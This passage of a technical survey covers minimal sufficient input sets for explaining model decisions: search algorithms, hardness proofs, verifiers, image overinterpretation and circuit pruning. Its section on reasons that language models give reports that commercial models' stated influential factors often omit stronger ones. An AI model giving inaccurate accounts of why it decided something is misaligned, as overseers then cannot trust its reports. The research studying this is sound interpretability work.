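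Some sets are sufficient only because of the replacement. An example comes from the same model's taste score for "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The rules attach each adjective to the nearest aspect, so in the intact review the second "amazing" describes the smell and has no effect on the taste score. But if the experimenter keeps only "Tastes" and the second "amazing", the nearest remaining aspect is the taste, and the model gives the full score. This set is sufficient and irreducible, but it is an artefact because the intact review gets its taste score from the first "amazing". A sufficiency test alone cannot distinguish such a set from a genuine one.

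Shapley values, which average a token's effect over all combinations of the other tokens, help in this case. They give the first "amazing" 0.42 and the second only 0.08. In "Tastes good, refreshing", however, they give each adjective 0.1, which does not show whether the model needs both adjectives or whether either is enough. Camburu and her co-authors suggest using the two kinds of explanation together. Their examples are hand-written rules, chosen because the correct answer is known. They argue that neural networks probably have the same problems, since they sometimes learn similar simple rules. The examples cannot show how common artefacts are in practice.

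### Consequences for stability

A method that returns only one of several valid sets can change its answer even when the model has not changed. In the three-token table at θ = 0.5, suppose an experimenter starts with all the tokens and drops each one in turn if the rest remain sufficient. Dropping a first leaves {b, c}, and neither of those tokens can then be dropped. Dropping b first leaves {a, c}, and dropping c then leaves {a}. These two runs on the same prompt produce sets with no tokens in common, so their Jaccard index, the number of members two sets share divided by the number found in either, is 0. The two genuine sets for "Tastes good, refreshing" have an index of 1/3.

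The same thing can happen between prompts. If a researcher rewords a prompt and the order of its tokens changes, a method that tries deletions from left to right may switch from {a} to {b, c} even if every share in the table stays the same. The sets would then look unstable even though the model's response to each combination of tokens had not changed. A more direct check is to test the old set on the new prompt. If it is still sufficient, the new set is an additional sufficient set rather than a replacement.

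This problem does not affect tokens that belong to every irreducible set, because the method returns them whichever set it finds. The decision trees had several such features per input, but the three-token example has none. The same problem arises with network components, so *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to recover a family of minimal circuits instead of a single one.

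## How minimal sets are found in an input

The simplest way to find a sufficient set is rank-and-cut. The experimenter measures how much of the output each token recovers alone, sorts the tokens by that score and adds them in order until the set reaches the threshold. The running example has 14 tokens, so this takes at most 28 model runs, 14 to score the tokens and up to 14 to add them.

In the three-token table, token a recovers 0.60 alone and b and c recover 0.45 each, so rank-and-cut starts with a. At θ = 0.8, adding b raises the share only to 0.70, and adding c raises it to 1.00. Rank-and-cut therefore returns all three tokens, although {b, c} is enough because it recovers 0.90. The contributions of b and c add up in full, while token a mostly duplicates what either of them provides. A second pass that tries to delete each token again would remove token a. At θ = 0.5, rank-and-cut returns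 only token a, which is already the smallest sufficient set.

Ranking single tokens always works if the model adds up a separate contribution from each one. The top three tokens then recover at least as much as any other three, so taking tokens from the top until they reach the threshold gives a smallest set. Ranking can fail badly when one token's effect depends on another. In "We had a hot dog", "hot" and "dog" each score zero alone, so they may end up anywhere in the ranking.

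### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues' algorithm, sufficient input subsets, starts from the full input and removes tokens, so that each decision takes the other remaining tokens into account.

1. Begin with every token in place. Mask each one in turn, run the model and put the token back. Then permanently mask the token whose absence left the highest score, and place it on a stack.
2. Repeat this with the remaining tokens until none is left. The token that survived longest is now at the top of the stack.
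3. Begin again with everything masked, and restore tokens from the top of the stack until the score reaches the cut-off. The restored tokens are the first sufficient set.
4. Mask that set and run the model on the other tokens. If they still reach the cut-off, go back to step 1 with those tokens only. Otherwise stop.

On the three-token table at θ = 0.5, the algorithm masks a first because {b, c} recovers 0.90, while {a, c} and {a, b} recover 0.70 each. Tokens b and c then tie at 0.45. If the algorithm masks b next and c last, restoring c gives 0.45, which is too low, and restoring b as well gives 0.90, so the first set is {b, c}. With b and c masked, a second search returns {a}, which recovers 0.60. An experimenter who stopped after one search would miss {a}, the smallest set. At θ = 0.8, the algorithm returns only {b, c}, which is the smallest set at that threshold.

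Carter and his co-authors prove that every set the algorithm returns is irreducible. Each round removes the token whose loss lowers the model's score least, so if removing that token takes the set below the cut-off, removing any other would too. They also prove that once all the returned sets are masked, the remaining tokens no longer reach the cut-off. No sufficient set is left among these unused tokens, but the algorithm may have missed sets that include tokens it has already used. If a fully masked input already reaches the cut-off, the decision is the model's default and the algorithm returns nothing.

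The algorithm keeps removing tokens after the score falls below the cut-off, because the score may rise again. In the invented shares for the review "Not bad, good", "good" alone recovers 0.8. If the share for "bad" and "good" together is raised from 0.2 to 0.45, the best first removal at θ = 0.5 is "not", which leaves 0.45. Stopping there would return all three words, but removing "bad" next raises the share to 0.8, so the algorithm returns "good". With the original 0.2, the best first removal is "good", because "not bad" recovers 0.4. The algorithm then never tests "good" alone, and it returns the whole review unless "not" or "bad" is sufficient alone. Backward selection can therefore miss a much smaller set, even though its result is irreducible.

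With p tokens, the first round takes p runs of the model, the next takes p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. That is 105 runs for 14 tokens and about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens. Finding k sets takes at most k times as many, so the number of runs is of order p²k. The runs within a round are independent, so a graphics processor can handle them as a batch. This reduces the number of consecutive steps to order pk but does not reduce the total computation.

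### The original experiments

The 2019 experiments used small networks built for single tasks. For beer reviews, Carter and his colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, to predict the aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for sets of words that by themselves kept the prediction at 0.85 or higher. They compared their method with three other ways of ranking the words: integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a blank input to the real one; LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the input; and masking one word at a time.

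They compared the rankings with backward selection in two ways. In one, they kept only as many words from each ranking as backward selection had kept, and the prediction often fell far below 0.85. In the other, called rank-and-cut, they added words from each ranking until the prediction reached 0.85, which produced significantly larger sets with many more unimportant words. Backward selection searches directly for sufficient sets, so its better results on this measure are unsurprising.

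In the DNA experiments, Carter and his co-authors used 422 datasets, each about a different protein that binds to DNA, with a separate convolutional network for each. They searched for sufficient sets in the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted binding. The sets were again shorter than those from the other rankings and preserved the prediction better. They also matched the known binding patterns in the JASPAR database more closely than the alternatives did. This comparison is a more independent test because the networks were not given JASPAR's patterns themselves, and it suggests that small sufficient sets can pick out something real in the data.

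A set that is sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for another model or for a person. Human annotators marked the sentences that expressed an opinion about a beer's aroma, but these sentences often failed to preserve the LSTM's prediction. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the researchers compared two networks of similar accuracy, using a cut-off of 0.7. Sets from a convolutional network consisted mainly of short, connected strokes, while those from a fully connected network were pixels scattered across the digit. Sets from either network were typically insufficient for the other.

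### Why the smallest set is hard to find

With a fixed replacement value, checking a proposed set takes one run of the model, but there can be too many sets to check. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding a smallest set for a neural network is NP-complete in this case. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time solutions to many well-known problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists.

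The other definitions of sufficiency make the problem harder because even checking one set can be difficult. Under the strict definition, the experimenter has to rule out a counterexample among all possible values of the other tokens. Under the probabilistic definition, the experimenter has to know what fraction of the completions change the decision, which is a counting problem. The same study places both versions in classes believed to be harder than NP. In practice, sampling can estimate the fraction quickly, but the experimenter still has to search over sets.

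Accepting a set somewhat larger than the smallest does not make the search tractable in the worst case. For an input with n features and a fixed replacement, Bassan and his co-authors prove that finding a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above 0. The whole input is at most n times as large as a non-empty smallest set, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than returning the whole input.

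Under the probabilistic definition, adding a token can destroy sufficiency, so an irreducible set may still contain a smaller sufficient set, as "Not bad, good" does. Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a sufficient set that contains no smaller one is NP-hard for neural networks. This holds even when the replacements come from a fixed list of examples, which makes the probability for any one set easy to compute. An irreducible set is still easy to find in that case, because the search only has to check that removing any single token makes the set insufficient.

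Their result also depends on explaining a single input. If the experimenter averages the probability over many inputs and looks for features that work for all of them, adding a feature never lowers the average. For a fixed list of examples, greedy deletion then finds, in polynomial time, a sufficient set that contains no smaller one.

These are worst-case results, and short prompts are often manageable. The 14 tokens of the running example have 16,384 subsets, so an experimenter can test all of them on GPT-2 small. A prompt of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ subsets, but if three tokens are sufficient, testing the smallest sets first takes at most 166,750 runs. If the smallest sufficient set has five tokens, the maximum is about 79 million.

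### Sampling and proof

Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) searches for a small set that meets the probabilistic definition and tests each candidate by drawing random values for the other tokens. Its text software can also draw replacements that resemble the original words, which makes the altered text a less unusual input for the model.

Sampling can only estimate whether a set is sufficient. If the decision changes on one completion in a thousand, 100 random samples will miss every such case about 90% of the time. This may not matter to someone who wants a set that usually works, but it matters if rare failures are serious. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) replaced each proof of sufficiency with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values, then tried to verify the sets this search found. Only 31% passed verification on a credit dataset and 25%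 on another financial dataset.

A proof needs a neural network verifier, a program that establishes whether any input in a specified region can produce a given output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual search. It starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time, using the verifier to check whether the decision could then change. A feature leaves the set if the decision could not change, and stays otherwise. One pass is enough to find a set that contains no smaller sufficient set, because under the strict definition adding a feature never destroys sufficiency.

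Many studies allow the free features to change only slightly from their original values. The proof then covers inputs close to the original, for example all images in which the free pixels differ slightly in brightness. It does not cover images in which those pixels show something else, so a set proved sufficient in this way can still fail when the experimenter replaces the free pixels with an average.

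The search needs one query per feature, and each query can take a lot of computation. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measures how one such method, VeriX, slows down as MNIST images grow from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, which raises the number of queries from 100 to 2,500. The researchers chose a small network, with two hidden layers of 50 units each, to reduce the number of queries that ran out of time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) takes advantage of the similarity between queries, which all concern the same network and the same image of a traffic sign and differ only in which features are fixed, but its search still has a time limit.

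The smallest set is much easier to find in a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. This structure meets the condition under which ranking works. Suppose such a model gives a score of 3.0 and decides "yes" for any score of at least 0. Freeing each of the four features could lower the score by up to 2.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 respectively. If the experimenter frees the three weakest, the score can fall by at most 2.9, so the strongest feature alone is sufficient. An experimenter who frees the strongest feature first cannot free any of the others, and is left with an irreducible set of three.

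Elboher and his co-authors use a verifier to rank the features by how far each could move the score towards the other decision. A binary search then finds where to cut the list, so the number of queries to the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In an ordinary network the share can fall and rise along the list, so the same search might end at the wrong place.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Time | One-by-one search, listed order | Time | One-by-one search, least sensitive first | Time |
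|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features | 36 s | 16.6 features | 635 s | 16.3 features | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features | 133 s | 12.4 features | 474 s | 3.8 features | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features | 318 s | 15.6 features | 146 s | 9.5 features | 250 s |

The new method was faster on two of the three datasets and slower on the home loans. The set sizes matter more for other kinds of model. In the decision trees of the previous section, irreducible sets were hardly larger than the smallest ones, but here they could be four times as large. The order of deletion accounted for almost all the difference on the credit data and almost none on the breast cancer data. These datasets are tables with at most a few dozen features. The researchers acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so nobody can currently obtain such a proof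 for a large language model.

### Search guided by responsibility

In ordinary networks, a useful ranking has to reflect how parts of the input work together. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a tool that produces such a ranking by testing combinations of large regions and then dividing the regions that matter. ReX splits an image into four rectangles at random and runs the classifier on every combination of them, with the others masked. A rectangle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest irreducible set of rectangles that includes it. A rectangle that preserves the label alone has a responsibility of 1. If two rectangles are needed together, each gets 0.5, whereas testing them one at a time would have given both zero.

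ReX then splits the responsible rectangles again. When two are needed together, it keeps one intact while it divides the other. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility. Because the result depends on where the first cuts fall, ReX repeats the process from 20 random starting points and averages the scores. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the model outputs the original label again. This last step is rank-and-cut, so the set is sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

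In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough to preserve the label "bus". The front tyre was enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one. A single random split gave a crude map of these areas, and repeating the process with more random splits made the map more precise.

Chockler and her co-authors applied the same final step to the rankings from other tools, so that differences in set size would reflect the rankings. On ImageNet with the classifier ResNet50, the sets from ReX covered an average of 3.3% of the image, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM (which uses gradients in a late layer), 6.5% for LIME and 41% for integrated gradients. All of these sets pass the same sufficiency test, but a poor ranking can make them more than ten times larger. Set size also depends on the model, and the sets from ReX grew to 17% of the image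 with a vision transformer.

ReX took about six seconds per image, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels. This efficiency relies on important pixels lying inside important regions. Chockler and her co-authors say that this assumption could fail, especially on images altered to deceive the classifier, but that they did not see it fail in practice. Text may be less suited to this search, since words that depend on each other can be far apart. In the running example, the first and second "John" are eight tokens apart.

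### Models trained to select their own sets

All these methods search after training and must repeat the search for every input. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues instead train the model to output the set along with its prediction, which they call sufficient subset training. A second output scores each token between 0 and 1, and the tokens that score at least 0.5 form the set. During training, the network processes each input twice, once in full and once with every token outside the set replaced. The training objective rewards a correct prediction, the same prediction after the replacement, and a small set.

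The researchers tested this on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, using BERT, a language model from 2018. The table below compares the trained models with searches on ordinary versions of BERT. A dash marks a figure the study does not report.

| Method | Share of tokens kept | Time per review | Prediction survives mask tokens | Prediction survives random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
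| Anchors | 1.1% | 22.4 s | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| Anchors with similar words | 1.2% | 19.7 s | 23.4% | 89.1% |
| Backward selection | 22.6% | 14.9 s | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| Trained with mask tokens | 29.0% | about 0.001 s | 98.1% | – |
| Trained with random tokens | 49.7% | about 0.001 s | – | 95.7% |

Anchors found tiny sets, but most of them failed when mask tokens replaced the rest of the input, and it exceeded the ten-minute limit on one review in five. The pass rates should also be compared with a baseline. On SNLI, where the task is to classify the relation between two sentences as one of three types, Anchors passed with random tokens on 35% of the inputs. A model that gave every masked input the same label would pass on about a third, since the three labels are roughly equally common.

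Backward selection passed the sufficiency test with mask tokens on only 49% of the SNLI inputs. The algorithm guarantees sufficiency, so the search and the test probably used different replacements or cut-offs. The trained models passed on more than 95% of the inputs, but one version kept 39% of the tokens and the other kept 54%.

Some of these large sets may be larger than the model needs. In a separate experiment on MNIST, the sets settled at half of the input when the reward for small sets was close to zero. Bassan and his co-authors attribute this to the random starting values of the second output, which lie on either side of the 0.5 cut-off. The sets of 49.7% and 54% from training with random tokens are also close to half of the input, so a stronger reward for small sets might have made them smaller.

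On ImageNet, the trained network kept 0.46% of the pixels and took about a ten-thousandth of a second. Backward selection found smaller sets, with 0.15% of the pixels, but took 262 seconds per image. When an attack slightly altered the other pixels, the prediction stayed the same for 81% of the trained network's sets and 77% of those from backward selection. Training reduced the classifier's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by less than one point on the two text tasks.

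The main limitation is that the method explains a new model. Training on masked inputs teaches the network to handle them, so a set that is sufficient for the trained version may not be sufficient for the original. The method also roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and it does not guarantee that a particular set is sufficient or irreducible.

### Predicting removals in long contexts

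Backward selection is impractical for the long documents that language models often answer questions about, because a context of 10,000 tokens would take about 50 million runs. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) predict the effect of removing text instead of measuring it for every answer. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which the model already computes and which determine how much each attention head takes from each earlier token. A simple average over all heads is unreliable because many heads attend to text that has little to do with the answer, so AT2 learns how much each head should count.

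The researchers took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, removed a random half of the text and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. They then fitted one coefficient per attention head so that the weighted attention to the removed tokens predicted this change. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once. Scoring the context for a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas methods that fit a separate prediction to each response need at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. The initial fitting therefore takes about as many runs as explaining 2,000 responses with those methods.

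The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The coefficients worked about as well on new tasks as coefficients fitted to those tasks. On HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones, the model's answers improved when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring passages and ran it again. This shows that the scores identify useful passages, but it does not test sufficiency, which would require the model to give the same answer as before.

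AT2 also predicts the effect of removing several pieces of text by adding up their scores. Like Shapley values, these scores cannot show whether the pieces are alternatives or are needed together. In the fast-food example, suppose an experimenter keeps or masks each relevant word at random with equal probability. For "We had burgers and fries", the classifier's average score is 4.0 with "burgers" and 1.5 without it. For "We had a hot dog", the average is 1.5 with "hot" and −1.0 without it. The difference is 2.5 in both sentences, and all four words get the same attribution score, although one word is sufficient in the first sentence and two are necessary in the second. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to add the words in order and run the model after each one.

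## Whether a minimal set shows what the model relies on

In their 2019 paper, Carter and colleagues wrote that the reason for a decision can be "unequivocally attributed" to the sufficient sets their algorithm returns. For a single set S, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the experimenter keeps S and replaces everything else, the model makes the same decision.
2. S is irreducible, so it has no member that the experimenter could also replace.
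3. Therefore the model made its original decision because of S.

Both premises describe masked inputs, so the conclusion about the intact input follows only if the model uses S in the same way in both cases, which may not be true. For example, in "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" supports the taste score only when masking has removed the word "smell".

Irreducibility shows that each member of S matters when everything outside S is removed, but in the full input, other tokens could produce the same answer. In "We had burgers and fries", "burgers" is an irreducible set, but "fries" could also have produced the answer, so irreducibility does not show that the model relied on "burgers".

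The 2019 claim is safer because it concerns the whole collection of sets. Replacing both "burgers" and "fries" changes the decision, so the decision depended on something in the collection. This does not show which sets the model used, and masking much of an input may also disturb a model in other ways.

### Overinterpretation in image classifiers

A sufficient set can also be meaningless to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a human. They looked for such cases in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

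The original backward selection is fast enough for CIFAR-10, but on a 299 × 299 pixel ImageNet image it would take about 4 billion runs. The researchers therefore wrote a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It ranks all the remaining pixels using the gradient from one backward pass, then masks 100 of them at once, so masking the whole image takes about 900 passes. It then restores pixels as the original does, but in blocks of 100. The resulting set is always sufficient, but it may not be irreducible, because the last block restored may include pixels the network did not need.

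On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks stayed at least 99% confident with sets that averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25 out of 1,024. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average to stay 90% confident. In a picture of a pizza, these pixels lay mainly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Four people then tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. Their accuracy was 19.2% when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when they saw 30%, and 68.2% when they saw half. Guessing would give 10%, and an earlier estimate of human accuracy on full images is about 94%. The test was small, and the participants had no practice with such images. The networks had none either, but they classified the 5% versions with over 92% accuracy.

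### Whether the pixels carry a real signal

Networks are often overconfident, so high confidence on a few pixels might not show that those pixels help predict the class. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone and tested them on test images reduced in the same way. They repeated this with randomly chosen pixels. They kept 5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of the original networks, trained on full images, and of the new ones.

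| Network and dataset | Original, full images | Original, selected pixels | Original, random pixels | New, selected pixels | New, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
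| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The researchers conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in both datasets, but the ImageNet figures are weak evidence for this. A new Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy with random pixels, only seven percentage points lower than with the selected pixels. Random pixels did slightly better, with 85.4% against 83.7%, when the true class only had to be among the network's five best guesses.

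The large gap on CIFAR-10 has another possible explanation. In both the training and test images, the search chose pixels that supported the first network's answer, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal that answer. Suppose a search always kept the top left pixel for cats and the top right one for dogs. A new network could then classify every image by checking which pixel was visible, whatever its colour. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class and badly distort an evaluation.

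The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate on full images but reached 94.9% when trained on pixels that ResNet18 had selected. ResNet18 is 95.2% accurate on full images but reached only 92.5% when trained on ResNet20's pixels. In both cases, accuracy was close to the full-image accuracy of the network that chose the pixels, which suggests that the new networks partly learned to infer that network's predictions from its selections. Carter and colleagues instead take the successful transfer as a sign that the pixels are predictive for any architecture.

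Without retraining, the sets barely transfer between networks. One ResNet18 had 94.8% accuracy on images reduced to the 5% of pixels selected for it, while a second ResNet18, differing only in its random starting values, had 25.8% on the same images. Retraining is also weak evidence of what the original network used, because it produces a different network. A ResNet18 trained only on selected pixels classified just 21% of full images correctly.

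The position of the pixels also depends on the search method. ResNet20's sets clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the algorithm broke ties, and with random tie-breaking they moved towards the centre. The gradient search also gave sets near the edges on CIFAR-10. The researchers correctly reply that every set is still sufficient, but they also infer from the ImageNet sets, which cluster at the borders, that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Those sets came from the gradient search, so the method may explain part of the pattern.

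### Newer vision models

The 2020 study focuses on convolutional networks and illustrates only one set from a vision transformer. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran a broader test in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, applying ReX, the responsibility-based search, to 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The Inception networks needed 23% to 25% of the image to keep their original label, the ResNets 13% to 14%, and standard vision transformers 10% to 16%. Two newer families, EVA and ConvNeXt, needed only 5% to 8%.

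Newer networks therefore have small sets too. It is less clear whether they overinterpret in the 2020 sense, because Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to classify the reduced images. They cite earlier findings that ReX's sets nearly always lie inside or overlap the region a person would outline as the object, which seems unlike the pizza example.

The two studies had opposite results for misclassified images. In the 2020 study, these images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, which the researchers took as a sign that errors rest on spurious patterns. In the 2025 study, they had larger sets in all 15 networks. The difference was largest in a ResNet, where sets averaged 18.7% of the image for misclassified images and 13.6% for correctly classified ones. The 2020 study required a fixed level of confidence and left out images below it, whereas ReX only requires the same label.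 The size of a set is thus a poor indicator of whether the model had a good reason for its classification.

### Unnatural inputs

A model trained on whole images or sentences may respond oddly when most of the input is missing. Its output may then show how it handles damaged inputs but little about its original decision. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that virtually every masked image in their search is unlike the training data, and they suggest that the size of a set indicates how robust a network is to such images. If so, EVA and ConvNeXt may have small sets because they are robust to blank pixels, rather than because they use less of the picture.

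One reply is to include masked inputs in training so that they are no longer unusual. Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a random 20% of the pixels set to zero. The sufficient sets grew, and accuracy on corrupted photographs rose by five to six percentage points. But masking 20% of an image is much milder than masking 95%. The sets also explain the new network instead of the original, as with the sufficient subset training described earlier.

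Sampled replacements avoid blanks because every value comes from a real input, but the combination can still be unnatural, as when four words from one review stand among random words from others. In the 2019 beer-review experiment, average and sampled values had similar effects. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found little difference between deleting words and masking them in four small language models. Such agreement makes it less likely that a result depends on one particular replacement. It doesn't answer the objection, because all of these inputs are unnatural and the model may mishandle them in similar ways.

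The third common reply is based on the accuracy of models trained on the sets alone. Its main weakness is leakage, since the selection of words can itself signal the label. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) suggests using the original and adapted models as lower and upper bounds on how informative the kept words are. An original BERT underestimates this because it has not been adapted to fragments, while an adapted one overestimates it because of leakage.

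Researchers have also tried to reduce the leakage. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares masks in the shape of the hidden object with broken-up masks, whose shape should give little information about the class. A technique called layer masking made predictions depend least on the mask's shape. Leakage is still a concern in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a separate test designed to limit it.

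A necessity test is a useful addition because it replaces only S, so the input stays close to a normal one when S is small. If the decision changes, the evidence that the model relied on S is much stronger than sufficiency alone would provide. If the decision does not change, the model may have had an alternative to S.

### Words that people select

The words that annotators mark as justifying a text's label may not be sufficient for a model to keep its prediction. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this on four kinds of model and six datasets by deleting all the unmarked words. On five of the datasets, the marked words preserved the predictions of RoBERTa, the most accurate model, less well than those of simpler classifiers such as logistic regression.

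In one example, RoBERTa had to decide whether two sentences about a man on a couch contradict each other. Annotators marked "sits" in the first sentence and "laying" in the second, which are enough for a person to decide. Given only these words, the model lost almost all its confidence, and they scored 0.002 on a scale where 1 means no loss. A friendly Wikipedia comment with no marked words scored 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that an empty set gets 0, as it does when measured by the share recovered.

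A low score can mean that annotators omitted a word the model needed, that the model relies on different evidence, or that it handles fragments badly. Retraining RoBERTa on the marked words improved its accuracy on such fragments in four of the six datasets. The improvement was significant on E-SNLI, the dataset with the couch example, which suggests that poor handling of fragments was part of the problem there. But the label may have leaked here too, because E-SNLI annotators had marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence implied the other and 16% when the pair was neutral. The retrained model could therefore partly infer the label from the number of words left.

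Kamp and colleagues tested words marked by human annotators in models with 110 to 160 million parameters. BERT was generally less confident with the marked words alone than with the full text, while ModernBERT was generally more confident. They argue that the score mostly reflects the effect of the removed context, which can work against the right answer. A poor score therefore does not prove that annotators chose the wrong words, and a good one does not show that the model reasons as they do.

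People and models agree to some extent. In their 2019 study of beer reviews, Carter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between how well the annotators' sentences preserved the model's prediction and how closely the algorithm's sets matched those sentences. The sets were more likely to fall inside the annotators' sentences when those sentences preserved the prediction.

### Reasons that language models give

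Language models can generate reasons for their own outputs, and the same interventions can test those reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., September 2026) tested them on two tasks with 100 synthetic inputs each. In one, a model chose one of 13 financial advisors based on a client profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data.

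The model also had to choose the three most influential factors from a fixed list and rank them. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, counting each level as a separate model for a total of eight. These are large commercial systems, whereas most research on sufficient sets uses small models.

To test necessity, the researchers changed one factor and measured how often the output changed in three trials. They either replaced a client field with the most different valid value or deleted a risky passage. To test sufficiency, they kept one factor and measured how often the output stayed the same. They marked the other 17 client fields as unknown, or deleted the other risky passages, but kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request. The table shows averages over the eight models. A rank correlation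 of 1 would mean that the stated order matched the measured one.

| Measure | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The reasons models state contain some information but are an unreliable guide to the strongest factors. When rating risk, for example, models named jailbreak attempts (efforts to bypass a model's safety rules) most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had larger effects. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of responses that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order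 of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

The 58% figure probably overstates the problem. It compares the best of 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials, so an unnamed factor may score higher by chance. Mean sufficiency was almost the same for the three named factors (0.264) and the three best unnamed ones (0.261).

Those low averages also show that one factor was rarely enough to preserve the choice of advisor. Pawar and colleagues did not keep the three named factors together, so the study does not establish whether they form a sufficient set. Each factor could score zero alone if a decision needs all three, just as the classifier needs both "hot" and "dog". *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) combines the verification steps that language models write when they judge whether a claim is real or fake. Even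 when the verdict was correct, the two most useful steps were sufficient in only 2.8% of cases, and four or fewer steps were sufficient in 12.9%.

The objection about unnatural inputs also applies to the advisor task, because a client profile with 17 unknown fields is unusual. Pawar and colleagues checked how the unknown marker affected the necessity results in two models. The choice changed in 61.5% of trials when they replaced the first-named factor with another valid value, and in 53.1% when they marked it as unknown. They did not make this comparison for sufficiency, where the marker replaces nearly the whole profile.

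## Minimal sets of internal components

The definition of a sufficient set for tokens also applies to components inside the network. The experimenter keeps a set of components, gives every other component a replacement value, and computes the share recovered with the same formula. If the set consists of edges, the experimenter replaces values on each connection separately. Suppose a set for the running example includes the edge from an early head to a name-copying head, but not the edge from that early head to the last MLP block. The name-copying head then receives the early head's output from the original prompt, while the MLP block receives the early head's output from the corrupted prompt. A circuit that reaches the threshold θ in this test is a sufficient set of edges.

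Even small models have many edges. Each attention head has three inputs: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which connect the token embeddings and every earlier component to each of these inputs, to each MLP block and to the final output. Backward selection would take about 528 million runs of the model, because it tests every remaining edge in every round. Methods for finding circuits therefore test each edge only once, or estimate its effect without testing it.

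### Pruning edges one at a time

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output.

1. Replace the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier replacements in place, and run the model.
2. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's output. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.
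3. If the additional change is below a cut-off, make the replacement permanent. Otherwise restore the edge. Then go to the next edge.

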